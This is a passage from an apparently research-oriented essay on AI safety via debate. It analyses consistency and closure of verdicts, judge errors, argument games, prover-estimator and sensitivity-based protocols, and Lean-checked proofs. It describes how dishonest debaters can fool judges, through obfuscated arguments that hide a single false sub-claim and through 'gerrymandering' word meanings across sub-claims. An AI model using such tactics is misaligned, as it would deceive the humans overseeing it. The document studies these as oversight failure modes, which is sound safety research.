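If a loss means that the claim is false, the laboratory adds the claim's negation to V. As long as it settles each claim and its negation in the same debate, V contains exactly one of the two. V is then closed if and only if it is indirectly consistent. If V were not closed, some claim d would follow from V but be missing from it. V would therefore contain ¬d, so both d and ¬d would follow from V. Conversely, a closed V that contains only one claim from each pair has no contradictory consequences.

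The theory of debate usually ties who loses to whether the claim is correct. Li and colleagues prove that, whatever the opponent does, Alice can win if the claim is correct by honestly breaking it into correct sub-claims, and Bob can win with overwhelming probability if it is incorrect by following the protocol.

If a loss means only that nobody has established the claim, a claim and its negation can both lose, and V contains neither. This makes consistency easier to achieve, but closure becomes a separate requirement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses prover-estimator debate, in which Alice supplies sub-claims and Bob estimates their probabilities. The protocol returns no answer when small changes in those probabilities could reverse the result. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider this safe, since no answer is better than a false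 one, but it can break closure. Suppose a claim is true only if fifty independent sub-claims are all true. Lowering the probability of each sub-claim from 99% to 98% lowers the probability of the claim from about 61% to about 36%. The protocol might therefore accept every sub-claim when each is debated separately, but give no answer on the claim that follows from them.

If a loss may just reflect bad play, so may a win, because Bob wins every debate that Alice loses. V then depends on how well the debaters played as much as on the claims themselves. The postulates are still useful for detecting errors. If a claim and its negation both win, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, although the contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which.

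### One function, one judge

Ideal play removes the third possibility. In the model Li and colleagues use, a function L gives the correct answer to every question, with L(x) = 1 for yes and L(x) = 0 for no. L depends on the judgment oracle's answers to small questions. If both debaters play perfectly, a claim x wins exactly when L(x) = 1. V is therefore the set of all such claims, and it is exactly as consistent and closed as L.

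When L assigns 1 to exactly the true claims, as in the prime-counting debate, V satisfies the postulates, because true claims are consistent and have only true consequences. But the theorems do not require L to be consistent or closed under logical consequence. In complexity theory, a claim and its negation are just two different inputs, and L may assign 1 to both.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how this could matter. They imagine a judge who would believe a claim in the social sciences if a majority of correct published papers supported it. Suppose there are three papers on a wage subsidy, all of them correct by the judge's standards:

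| | The subsidy raised wages | The subsidy raised employment | The subsidy raised both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paper 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Paper 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Perfect debaters would establish that the subsidy raised wages, that it raised employment, and that it did not raise both. V would be directly consistent but neither closed nor indirectly consistent, even though nobody argued badly or misread a paper. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma.

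Li and colleagues' definition of a decomposition excludes some of these cases. All parties agree in advance on an aggregator, a simple algorithm that takes a claim x, sub-claims y₁, …, y_q and an answer to each sub-claim. The aggregator may reject a proposed decomposition, but if it accepts one, it must return the correct answer L(x) whenever it receives the correct answers L(y₁), …, L(y_q).

Take an aggregator that says yes exactly when every sub-claim is true. If it accepts the decomposition of x into y₁ and y₂, and both sub-claims are in V, then x must be in V as well. That is closure for the inference from y₁ and y₂ to x, and the definition assumes it from the start. (The definition also demands something that closure doesn't, namely that x be false if either sub-claim is false.)

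Closure therefore holds for the inferences that the aggregator accepts, but the aggregator may reject others. In the subsidy example, every aggregator must reject either the majority vote or the step from "it raised wages" and "it raised employment" to "it raised both". A human judge would probably find the rejected step reasonable.

### When human judgments conflict

So far, the judge's answers have been consistent, and the problems have come from combining them. But people's answers may also conflict with one another. Suppose the judge says yes to all three car park premises: p (Tom is at the office), p → q and p → ¬q, where q means that his car is in the car park. The aggregator lets Alice decompose q into the first two premises and ¬q into the first and third. L(q) and L(¬q) must therefore both equal 1.

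If the aggregator also answers ¬q by reversing the answer to q, L(¬q) must be 0. No function L can meet all these conditions, so an honest debater has no correct answer to defend and the theorems about debate don't apply. If the aggregator has no rule for negation, L does exist, but ideal play puts both q and ¬q into V.

Li and colleagues require the aggregator's steps to be easy for people to verify. This requirement wouldn't help here, because each step is an ordinary deduction and the conflict appears only when someone compares the two.

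Buhl and colleagues face a related problem in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. They cannot check directly whether a debate gives true answers, so they compare it with an ideal process called M. M constructs every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess every path through them. Their argument holds only if debate gives nearly the same outputs as M and M's outputs are mostly true. If human judgments conflict, a debate that matches M perfectly will reproduce the conflict.

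Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry about systematic errors, such as those from bias or emotion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect such errors to be common in alignment research, because much of it lacks clear criteria for success.

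A low error rate limits direct contradictions. If a laboratory debates a thousand claims and, separately, their negations, and 1% of the verdicts are wrong, there are twenty wrong verdicts. A claim and its negation can both win only if at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so this can happen in at most twenty pairs. Violations of closure have no comparable limit, because one false claim can be a premise in any number of inferences.

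The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to make debate tolerate some errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that rejects the judge's answers on at most a fraction ε of questions, and he can replace each rejected answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives any errors on up to that fraction of questions.

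This would also help with consistency, although the post doesn't discuss the postulates. Suppose correcting some fraction ε of the judge's answers would remove all the conflicts. An argument that survives errors in any fraction ε of the answers also survives this correction. Every claim that wins under Bob's rule would therefore win under the same corrected judge, so the winners would be consistent. In the car park example, Bob could reject the judge's view that Tom is at the office, and Alice would lose whether she defended q or ¬q.

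The phrase "a fraction of questions" is ambiguous. If it means the questions people normally ask, trained debaters might steer towards strange ones that people usually get wrong. If it means the questions that come up in debates, the assumption about human accuracy is harder to justify. One commenter on the post also worried that Bob would become too powerful. In their analogy, the oracle knows which computer programs eventually stop, and the debate is about a single program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could reject them all and win even when Alice was right.

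It is also unclear how to set ε, since many of the questions have no known answers to check people's judgments against. A reply under the post suggests comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger and more expert teams. Failing that, a developer could raise ε until debates stopped producing useful results and then lower it a little. This would give roughly the largest ε at which debates are still useful, which might be smaller than the judge's true error rate.

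Bob's rule for rejecting answers could also be too large to write down. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him about each answer. Cliff returns to his saved state after every question, so he cannot adjust his rejections during the debate. Random checks ensure that he doesn't reject too often. But Cliff would have to anticipate a great deal before the debate began, and the post offers no full solution.

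### Winning both sides of a dispute

Even an unbiased judge can reach contradictory verdicts when both sides have equally good arguments. In the coffee dispute, the base is {p, ¬p}, and each premise forms an admissible set by itself. If winning a debate only requires a defensible position, p can therefore win one debate and ¬p another.

*Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) gives an example from a university database. The proponent claims that Victor is a researcher because he teaches a graduate course, which only full professors do. The opponent objects that he is a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers. The proponent replies that Victor also teaches that undergraduate course, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers cannot be teaching assistants. The opponent has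 no further objection and concedes.

But someone could defend the claim that Victor is a teaching assistant just as successfully, so Ho and Schlobach's system reports only that he is "possibly" a researcher. That is compatible with "possibly a teaching assistant". The winning claims contradict each other only if the laboratory records them without the word "possibly".

One remedy is to accept a claim only if it belongs to the grounded extension. For {p, ¬p}, the grounded extension is empty, so both claims lose. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, so claims that win separate debates all come from the same set if the debates use the same framework. Under the ASPIC+ conditions, that set is consistent and closed. However, this remedy leaves evenly balanced questions unanswered. A laboratory using it would also have to stop treating a loss as proof of the opposite claim. Otherwise,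 it would add ¬p to V when p lost and p when ¬p lost.

Accepting only what holds in every preferred extension is less cautious. If p and ¬p each lead to r, then r belongs to V even though the dispute over p remains open. Caminada and Amgoud showed that the resulting set is closed and consistent if every extension is.

Another remedy is to keep a record of commitments that carries over from one debate to the next, like the public store in Modgil's dialogues. Once p has won, anyone defending ¬p has to address the earlier verdict. This rules out contradictory winners, but V then contains whichever of p and ¬p was debated first. An early mistake can also keep true claims out of V later, unless the laboratory is willing to reopen old debates.

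The record has to belong to the laboratory, not to the individual debaters. A model assigned to defend p in one debate and ¬p in another contradicts itself only because it followed instructions.

Checking the record for a claim's negation doesn't catch every inconsistency. Suppose the record contains p and p → q, and Alice defends ¬q. No entry directly contradicts her claim. To show the inconsistency, Bob needs a falsum argument of the kind D'Agostino and Modgil introduced, which here would suppose p, p → q and ¬q and derive a contradiction.

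Without the shared record, falsum arguments do not help with {p, ¬p}, because Bob can suppose only what Alice has committed to, and she commits to only one of the two premises in each debate. The two remedies therefore work best together. The record gathers commitments from separate debates, and falsum arguments expose conflicts among them. Someone still has to find the conflicts, which becomes harder as the record grows.

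### Gerrymandering and cross-examination

Debaters can also create an inconsistency within a single argument by changing what a word means, which Buhl and colleagues call "gerrymandering". Suppose Alice claims that Tom's car is in the car park and offers two sub-claims: Tom is at the office, and his car is in the car park whenever he is at the office. If Bob challenges the first sub-claim, Alice says that "at the office" means working today and points out that Tom is answering emails. If Bob challenges the second, she says it means being in the building. Each sub-claim is true in the sense she gives it, but together they don't support her conclusion.

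A judge who sees only the final sub-claim never sees the other definition. Expanding every branch, as M does, does not help, because the judge still assesses each branch separately. Buhl and colleagues therefore list this as a way in which M itself could accept false claims. It would also make closure misleading, because V might contain both of Alice's sub-claims, and the conclusion would follow from their wording but not from what the judge accepted.

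Cross-examination addresses this with saved copies of a debater, much like Cliff. Bob questions a copy of Alice from before she knew which sub-claim he would challenge. He challenges the second sub-claim if the copy says that "at the office" means working today, and the first if it says that the phrase means being in the building. If Alice later gives a different definition, Bob can show the judge the copy's answer. Because the copies cannot confer, Alice has to settle on one meaning in advance.

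In theory, this makes debate much more powerful. Buhl and colleagues note that with unlimited debaters and a polynomial-time judge, debate with cross-examination can answer every question in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be too long for the judge to read, but Bob can question separate copies of Alice about different parts of it and look for answers that don't match.

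According to Buhl and colleagues, cross-examination penalises inconsistency between claims at the same level of a debate, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol on which they base their safety case, does not. They hope a future protocol will combine the strengths of both.

Cross-examination would not stop both p and ¬p from winning, because Alice can defend p in one debate and ¬p in another and answer every question consistently within each. To penalize inconsistency between debates, Bob would have to question a copy of Alice from before she learned which claim she would defend, and use the same answer in both debates. But if the evidence is evenly balanced, the copy may have no good reason to prefer either claim, so forcing it to choose would give a consistent but arbitrary verdict. Letting it answer "undecided" would bring back the grounded solution, in which neither claim wins.

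### Argument games

The closest published protocols to a debate with these guarantees are argument games, in which a proponent defends an argument and an opponent attacks it. Castagna (2023), in *Dialectical Argument Game Proof Theories for Classical Logic*, designed such games for D'Agostino and Modgil's dialectical arguments. The games keep those arguments' rules on suppositions, so the opponent may suppose any premise that the proponent's current strategy commits to.

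Players can return to an earlier argument instead of answering the latest one, but every move must change who is ahead. If the proponent switches strategy and stops relying on a premise, any attack that supposed that premise lapses, though it can apply again if the proponent goes back to the premise. These rules stop the players from spending effort on moves that make no difference.

In Castagna's game for admissible extensions, a rule about repetition means that for {p, ¬p}, proponents of p and of ¬p can each win in separate games. The proponent may repeat an argument within the same line of play, but the opponent may not. A proponent of p asserts p, the opponent replies with ¬p, and the proponent answers with p again. The opponent's remaining attacks all rely on ¬p, so the proponent can answer them the same way and eventually wins. The same strategy works for a proponent of ¬p.

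In the game for the grounded extension, the restriction applies to the proponent instead. Every possible reply to ¬p relies on p, so the proponent of p runs out of new arguments and loses. A proponent of ¬p loses for the same reason.

Castagna proves that both games are sound and complete for finite frameworks. The proponent has a winning strategy in the first game exactly when the argument belongs to some admissible extension, and in the second game exactly when it belongs to the grounded extension. The framework may be partial, as long as it meets D'Agostino and Modgil's conditions.

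The proponent's winning arguments also never conflict, and nobody has to check this separately, because D'Agostino and Modgil's consistency proof applies to them. But the proof covers only one game at a time. Winning arguments from different games are consistent because there is only one grounded extension.

Ho and Schlobach prove that another dialogue system is sound and complete for credulous, grounded and sceptical acceptance. Their system handles conflicts among more than two statements, which are hard to express in frameworks where one argument attacks another. *A Nonmonotonic Proof Theory for Dialectical Argumentation* (2024) gives reasoners with limited resources a proof system that is sound and complete for the dialectical version of grounded acceptance.

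All these results differ from AI debate in what counts as winning. Castagna's proponent needs a winning strategy, a tree of replies that covers every attack the opponent could legally make. An AI debate follows one path through such a tree. Dialogical logic, an older theory that explains logical validity through dialogue, makes the same distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* explains that an assertion is valid only if its proponent can win whatever the opponent does. Winning a single exchange may show only that the opponent missed a good reply.

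The opponent's role differs too. Castagna writes that the opponent strictly speaking "never wins", because its purpose is to help test the proponent's argument. If the proponent loses the grounded game, the argument is not in the grounded extension, but its conclusion may still be true. AI debate rewards the opponent for winning, which gives it a reason to look for strong attacks, but also to mislead the judge.

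Argument games have no judge. The rules determine who wins, and the framework already records which attacks succeed. In an AI debate, a human judge has to decide whether an inference is valid and which of two arguments is stronger. If those decisions vary from one debate to the next, the debates no longer share a framework, and the uniqueness of the grounded extension no longer guarantees consistent verdicts.

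Even with a perfect judge, a single debate matches the result of a winning strategy only if both sides play logically perfectly. In Castagna's games, this means using every relevant argument in the framework, which may contain only a small part of the arguments the premises allow. The original theory of AI debate required much more, because it assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, according to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023).

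## Debaters with limited computation

Real debaters have far less computing power than the original theory assumed, and sometimes neither can find the flaw in a false argument. Theorists have since designed protocols for limited debaters, each of which restricts the arguments an honest debater can use. The newest protocol's restriction conflicts with the closure postulate.

### Obfuscated arguments

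*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems, judged by people who knew little physics. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules several times to stop evasive or ambiguous play, but one dishonest tactic remained. A debater could support a false answer with many plausible sub-claims, at least one of which was false, and neither side could tell which.

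Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Bob says that it has smaller factors and supports this with a primality test, which can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. Alice says that it has none, and offers two sub-claims: no factor lies below some number X, and none lies above it. Bob knows that at least one sub-claim is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and no known method does that quickly on an ordinary computer. Alice can likewise claim that Bob's proof contains an error she can't locate. If the judge samples a step from either argument, it will almost certainly look right.

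Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could explain that an error in his short proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying and saw no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and two of them had around 30 sub-claims each even with less than half of the tree written out. They were fragile too, because the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a sub-claim to side with the honest debater.

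They also give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and A → F. Exactly one of these is false. She then picks two more such statements, B and C, and splits each claim again:

- A becomes B → A and (B → A) → A.
- A → F becomes C → (A → F) and (C → (A → F)) → (A → F).

Exactly one of the four new claims is false, and which one depends on whether A, B and C are true. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of the 1,024 claims is false, so a random check finds it less than 0.1% of the time.

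Even a depth-0 reasoner can see that the 1,024 claims and ¬F cannot all be true, because F follows from the claims by repeatedly inferring y from x and x → y, which takes no case splits. Bob can therefore build a falsum argument that commits to ¬F and supposes all of Alice's claims. In D'Agostino and Modgil's framework, this could be enough to challenge her claims without saying which of them is false. If ¬F ranks above Alice's claims under the Elitist ranking, it survives her counterattack. If all the premises rank equally, the grounded extension contains neither ¬F nor any of her claims. In a recursive debate, by contrast, Bob has to pick one sub-claim and contest it.

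Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to be searched for a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind.

### How few questions the judge needs

Obfuscation is a problem for the debaters, and giving the judge more time would not solve it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge has to read surprisingly few bits of the question and the debate to reach the right verdict.

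Suppose the question can be settled by a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify the gate Bob chose and three more for its output and two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 for a billion gates.

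No protocol can do much better. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has at most about 2^ℓ different places to look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs to read about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the problems for which this number grows only logarithmically with the size of the input are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some extra help for each input length. In theory, then, the judge needs to read very few bits to decide any question that debate can answer.

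But these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, since the debaters still have to fill in the value of every gate in the circuit and find the one that is wrong. The paper leaves debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the honest debater's computation but not the dishonest debater's. It covers questions that a person could settle by checking a long but manageable argument step by step. Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest side needs time on the order of T log T, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. If the judge's answers never vary, the judge answers a constant number of questions, however long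 the argument is.

This rules out the false argument about RSA-2048. Alice would have to go through more than 10³⁰⁰ possible factors to write it out in full, while Bob's proof that the number is composite is short enough to write down. But debaters also can't use true arguments that are too long to write out, even though debate was originally meant to make writing them out unnecessary.

Human judgments vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to a judge who says yes to each question with some probability. They illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them call it clearly flawed.

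Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires a bound K such that shifting every probability by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. The number of questions grows with K², and the constants in the proof are so large that the judge would answer a single disputed question millions of times even when K is 1. A simple conjunction, where n judgments must all be yes, can already have a K of n, so the number of questions can grow with n².

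### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep the short path through a large tree without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Its designers released it in June 2025. A revised version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), corrects an error in the main theorem.

Alice, the prover, splits the claim into q sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose estimated probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim with the probability his new estimates imply, and rewards Alice if she predicted the direction of the discrepancy. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

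Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. Her rewards are proportional to these errors, so they are small. In the original game Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw, but here Alice gains little unless she can find a flaw in his estimates.

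Both debaters have limited computing power, and Bob needs somewhat more than Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about them:

- If Alice is dishonest, some Bob of limited size can hold down her average reward over a range of questions. The proof doesn't require her argument to be stable.
- If Alice is honest, she can earn a guaranteed reward against any Bob, provided that she can answer every sub-claim and that her argument is stable.

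An argument is stable with parameter ρ if a chance of error of at most ε in each sub-claim causes a chance of error of at most ρε in the main claim, even when the errors are not independent. Suppose a claim requires fifty sub-claims all to be true, and each is wrong 2% of the time. If exactly one is wrong on every occasion, the claim is always false, so its stability parameter is 50. The error arose because the earlier version of the paper measured changes in conditional probabilities, which assume the truth or falsity of other sub-claims.

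These guarantees are averages over many questions, so an individual verdict can be wrong. They also describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his in response, so a Bob who beats one dishonest Alice may not beat another. The bound on Bob's size contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten sub-claims. The procedure that constructs Bob requires the true answers, so the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him.

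### Sensitivity

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol removes some of these limits for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and gives an answer to each. Bob checks how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of Alice's argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. After d rounds, the judge answers the remaining question.

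In their example of a majority vote among papers, suppose Alice says that two thirds support her claim. She can be wrong about the majority only if she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, so his chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4, and the claim's fractional block sensitivity is 4. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one error is enough to overturn the majority. Bob's chance may then be only 1 in 50, and the sensitivity is 50.

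In the general definition, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the main claim has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible total weight of all the sub-claims. If 66 of 99 papers support the main claim, at least 17 must be wrong to destroy the majority. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 makes a total of about 3.9, close to the 4 in the rounded example. If only 50 of the 99 support it, each needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. Bob then picks sub-claims with probability proportional to their weights, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of finding an error if the main claim is wrong.

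He needs to find an error in every round, so his chance over d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d. With a sensitivity ρ of 4 and three rounds, this minimum is 1 in 64, and about 290 separate debates would catch a false claim with 99% probability. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking the whole tree could take 970,299 questions. With a sensitivity of 50, the minimum falls to 1 in 125,000, and the laboratory would need more than half a million debates for the same probability of catching a false claim.

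An honest Bob needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which sub-claims are false. His guarantee holds for each question, even against a dishonest Alice with unlimited computing power. An honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, provided she can answer her own sub-claims. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both sides, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would.

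| Protocol | Computing power | What an honest Alice needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited for both | Steps that the judge can check | The right side wins under perfect play |
| Doubly-efficient | Limited for the honest side only | An argument she can write out in full | The right side can win each question |
| Prover-estimator | Limited for both, with more for Bob | A stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer | Mostly right answers in equilibrium |
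| Block sensitivity | Limited for the honest side only | An argument of low sensitivity whose sub-claims she can answer | The right side can win each question |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every branch ends in a different question for the judge. Bob and the judge together then need on the order of ρ^d answers, even if Bob is honest and they can see the whole tree. With fewer, they are likely to miss some set of errors that would overturn the claim. This count includes the answers that Bob works out himself by predicting what the judge would say, so it is consistent with the result that the judge needs to read only a few bits.

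The same obstacle arises in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which uses one AI system and no opponent. Its protocol lets a person spot-check a computation if errors in a small fraction of the human answers would not change the output. The paper cites a proof by other researchers that no such protocol can work for all computations, because the checker must look at every answer when the output depends on every answer.

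### Why a true conjunction can lose

Li and colleagues do not discuss closure, but their definitions and theorems are enough to work out what happens to a conjunction, a claim that several other claims are all true.

Let c be the claim that c₁, …, cₙ are all true, and suppose that they are. An honest Alice answers yes to each. Any single error would make c false, so each sub-claim needs a weight of at least 1, and the sensitivity is n, which is also the value Li and colleagues give. If n is above the protocol's limit, Alice loses at once, even though she is right about everything.

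She could try splitting c in stages. With a limit of 4, she can divide 64 claims into four groups of 16, each group into four groups of 4, and each of those into single claims. Every split now passes the check. But if one claim is false, Bob has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing the right branch at each of three stages, or 1 in 64 overall, the same as picking from all 64 at once. In general, splitting n claims into b groups at each stage takes log_b n stages, so Bob's overall chance is 1 in n whatever the limit b.

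The individual claims need arguments too. Suppose each takes three rounds with a sensitivity of 4 per round, for a total of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The argument for c then takes six rounds and has a total sensitivity of 64 × 64 = 4,096. If the 64 arguments really are that sensitive and rest on different questions to the judge, rearranging them can't lower the total. Li and colleagues treat the whole tree as a single function from the judge's answers to the verdict in one version of their lower bound. The function's sensitivity depends only on which answers could overturn the verdict, and for a conjunction of true claims the separate sensitivities add up.

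Now suppose a laboratory allows every claim three rounds and 290 debates. All 64 claims win, but Alice can't present her argument for c because it needs six rounds. The verdict set therefore contains c₁ to c₆₄ but not c, which follows from them deductively, so closure fails.

If the laboratory treats a loss as proof of falsity, it also adds ¬c to the verdict set. The 64 claims and ¬c cannot all be true, so indirect consistency fails as well, even though no two members of the set directly contradict each other. The theorem that an honest Alice wins whenever she is right doesn't prevent this, because it assumes a decomposition within the protocol's limits.

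Allowing more rounds without running more debates would not solve the problem. An honest Alice would win with c, but a dishonest Alice with one false claim among the 64 could also win with it up to 93% of the time. The laboratory would need nearly 19,000 debates to catch her with 99% probability.

That is about as much work as debating all 64 claims separately, which suggests a solution that takes less. Once each part has won its own debate, the laboratory could accept c without a new one. If c is false, at least one part is false, and the debates on that part will expose the error with 99% probability. This works in theory because the judgment oracle defines the right answers. It is less safe if human judges make mistakes, since the conjunction is true only if they were right about all 64 parts.

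Debating ¬c as well would show the laboratory that c's loss didn't prove it false. To defend ¬c, Alice has to name a part of c that she says is false. Only an error about that part could overturn her claim, so the sensitivity of this step is 1 and Bob knows which part to check. If all the parts are true, he can refute her in an ordinary debate on the part she names, and neither c nor ¬c wins. But both could also lose if c is false and nobody can tell which part is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty, in which an outside observer can't tell a sound conjunction from an obfuscated one.

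Closure fails for only some inferences. Going from p to "p or r" adds no sensitivity, because Alice can defend the disjunction by defending p alone, although this may take an extra round. Inferring q from p and p → q adds together the sensitivities of the two premises, so q can win if both are well within the limit. If q then serves as a premise, the sensitivity keeps growing, much as depth can add up when a limited reasoner chains inferences. Raising the limit only moves the point at which closure fails.

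D'Agostino and Modgil's weaker closure postulate covers only arguments that the reasoner has built. Debate can still violate it, because Alice may have built the argument for c, and even be able to state it in a sentence, but the rules of the debate keep it out. The postulate is satisfied only if "built" means "admitted by the protocol", and then satisfying it shows little about what the debaters know.

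The derivation also assumes that no better argument for c exists. If all 64 claims follow from one well-supported generalisation, Alice can defend that instead. If the claims rest on the same few pieces of evidence, their sensitivities don't simply add up, because one check covers many claims.

### Do fragile arguments deserve to lose?

Li and colleagues consider the limit on sensitivity natural because human judgments are fuzzy, so we should distrust any argument that a single wrong judgment could overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same point about prover-estimator debate and add that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety, since the protocol rejects unstable arguments.

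This is a good reply when the evidence is noisy. Small doubts about 64 separate judgments can add up, so a laboratory can have reason to accept each claim and still seriously doubt that all of them are true. Philosophers call this conflict the lottery paradox. On this view, the postulate is too strict and the protocol is working properly.

The reply is weaker when a task succeeds only if every part is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate with the example of an AI system that drafts laws and contracts for clients who need every passage to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues borrow the example and also require every passage to be correct, a standard that a contract with one wrong clause out of 64 would fail. But their main protocols work only for outputs that remain acceptable with a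 few wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random errors but does not make a conjunction less sensitive in the worst case. If three people judge each of 64 clauses, two wrong answers about the same clause are enough to change the verdict. That is two answers out of 192, compared with one out of 64 when one person judges each clause, so the sensitivity by Li and colleagues' measure rises from 64 to 96.

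For a large software change, prover-estimator debate would give Alice an incentive to supply good test coverage. Many tests together can support the claim that the code works even if Bob doubts any one of them, which makes this evidence more robust than an argument that each line is correct. But the tests could all miss a rare bug, so they support a weaker conclusion than a sound line-by-line argument would.

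Whether rejection is safe also depends on what the laboratory does next. If it leaves a true conjunction undecided, the only loss is some usefulness, but if it records the conjunction as false, the verdict set then contains an error that other debates may rely on.

### Machine-checked sub-claims

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of arguments that are fragile yet trustworthy. One wrong step can ruin a proof of a thousand steps, but mathematicians still accept such proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

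This avoids the lower bound because Lean is not a black box. Its rules are public, and a computer can apply them to every step. Checking a conjunction of a million formally proved claims takes computing time but no human judgment, so closure is no longer a problem for that part of the verdict set.

AI systems can now supply such proofs for research mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, formally and informally, but warn that formalising everything in a hurry could do lasting damage. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of them formalised, because of a sign error.

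A proof can pass the check and still prove the wrong statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Nobody could prove this version, but a different mistake could make a statement easier to prove than the intended one. The code may also cover less than the paper does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

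A debate could ask the human judge whether the formal statement means what Alice claims. An expert can usually answer quickly if the statement is short, but for a long statement the answer is itself a fragile conjunction. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and an error in any of them could change the theorem's meaning. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. It describes the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement unprovable.

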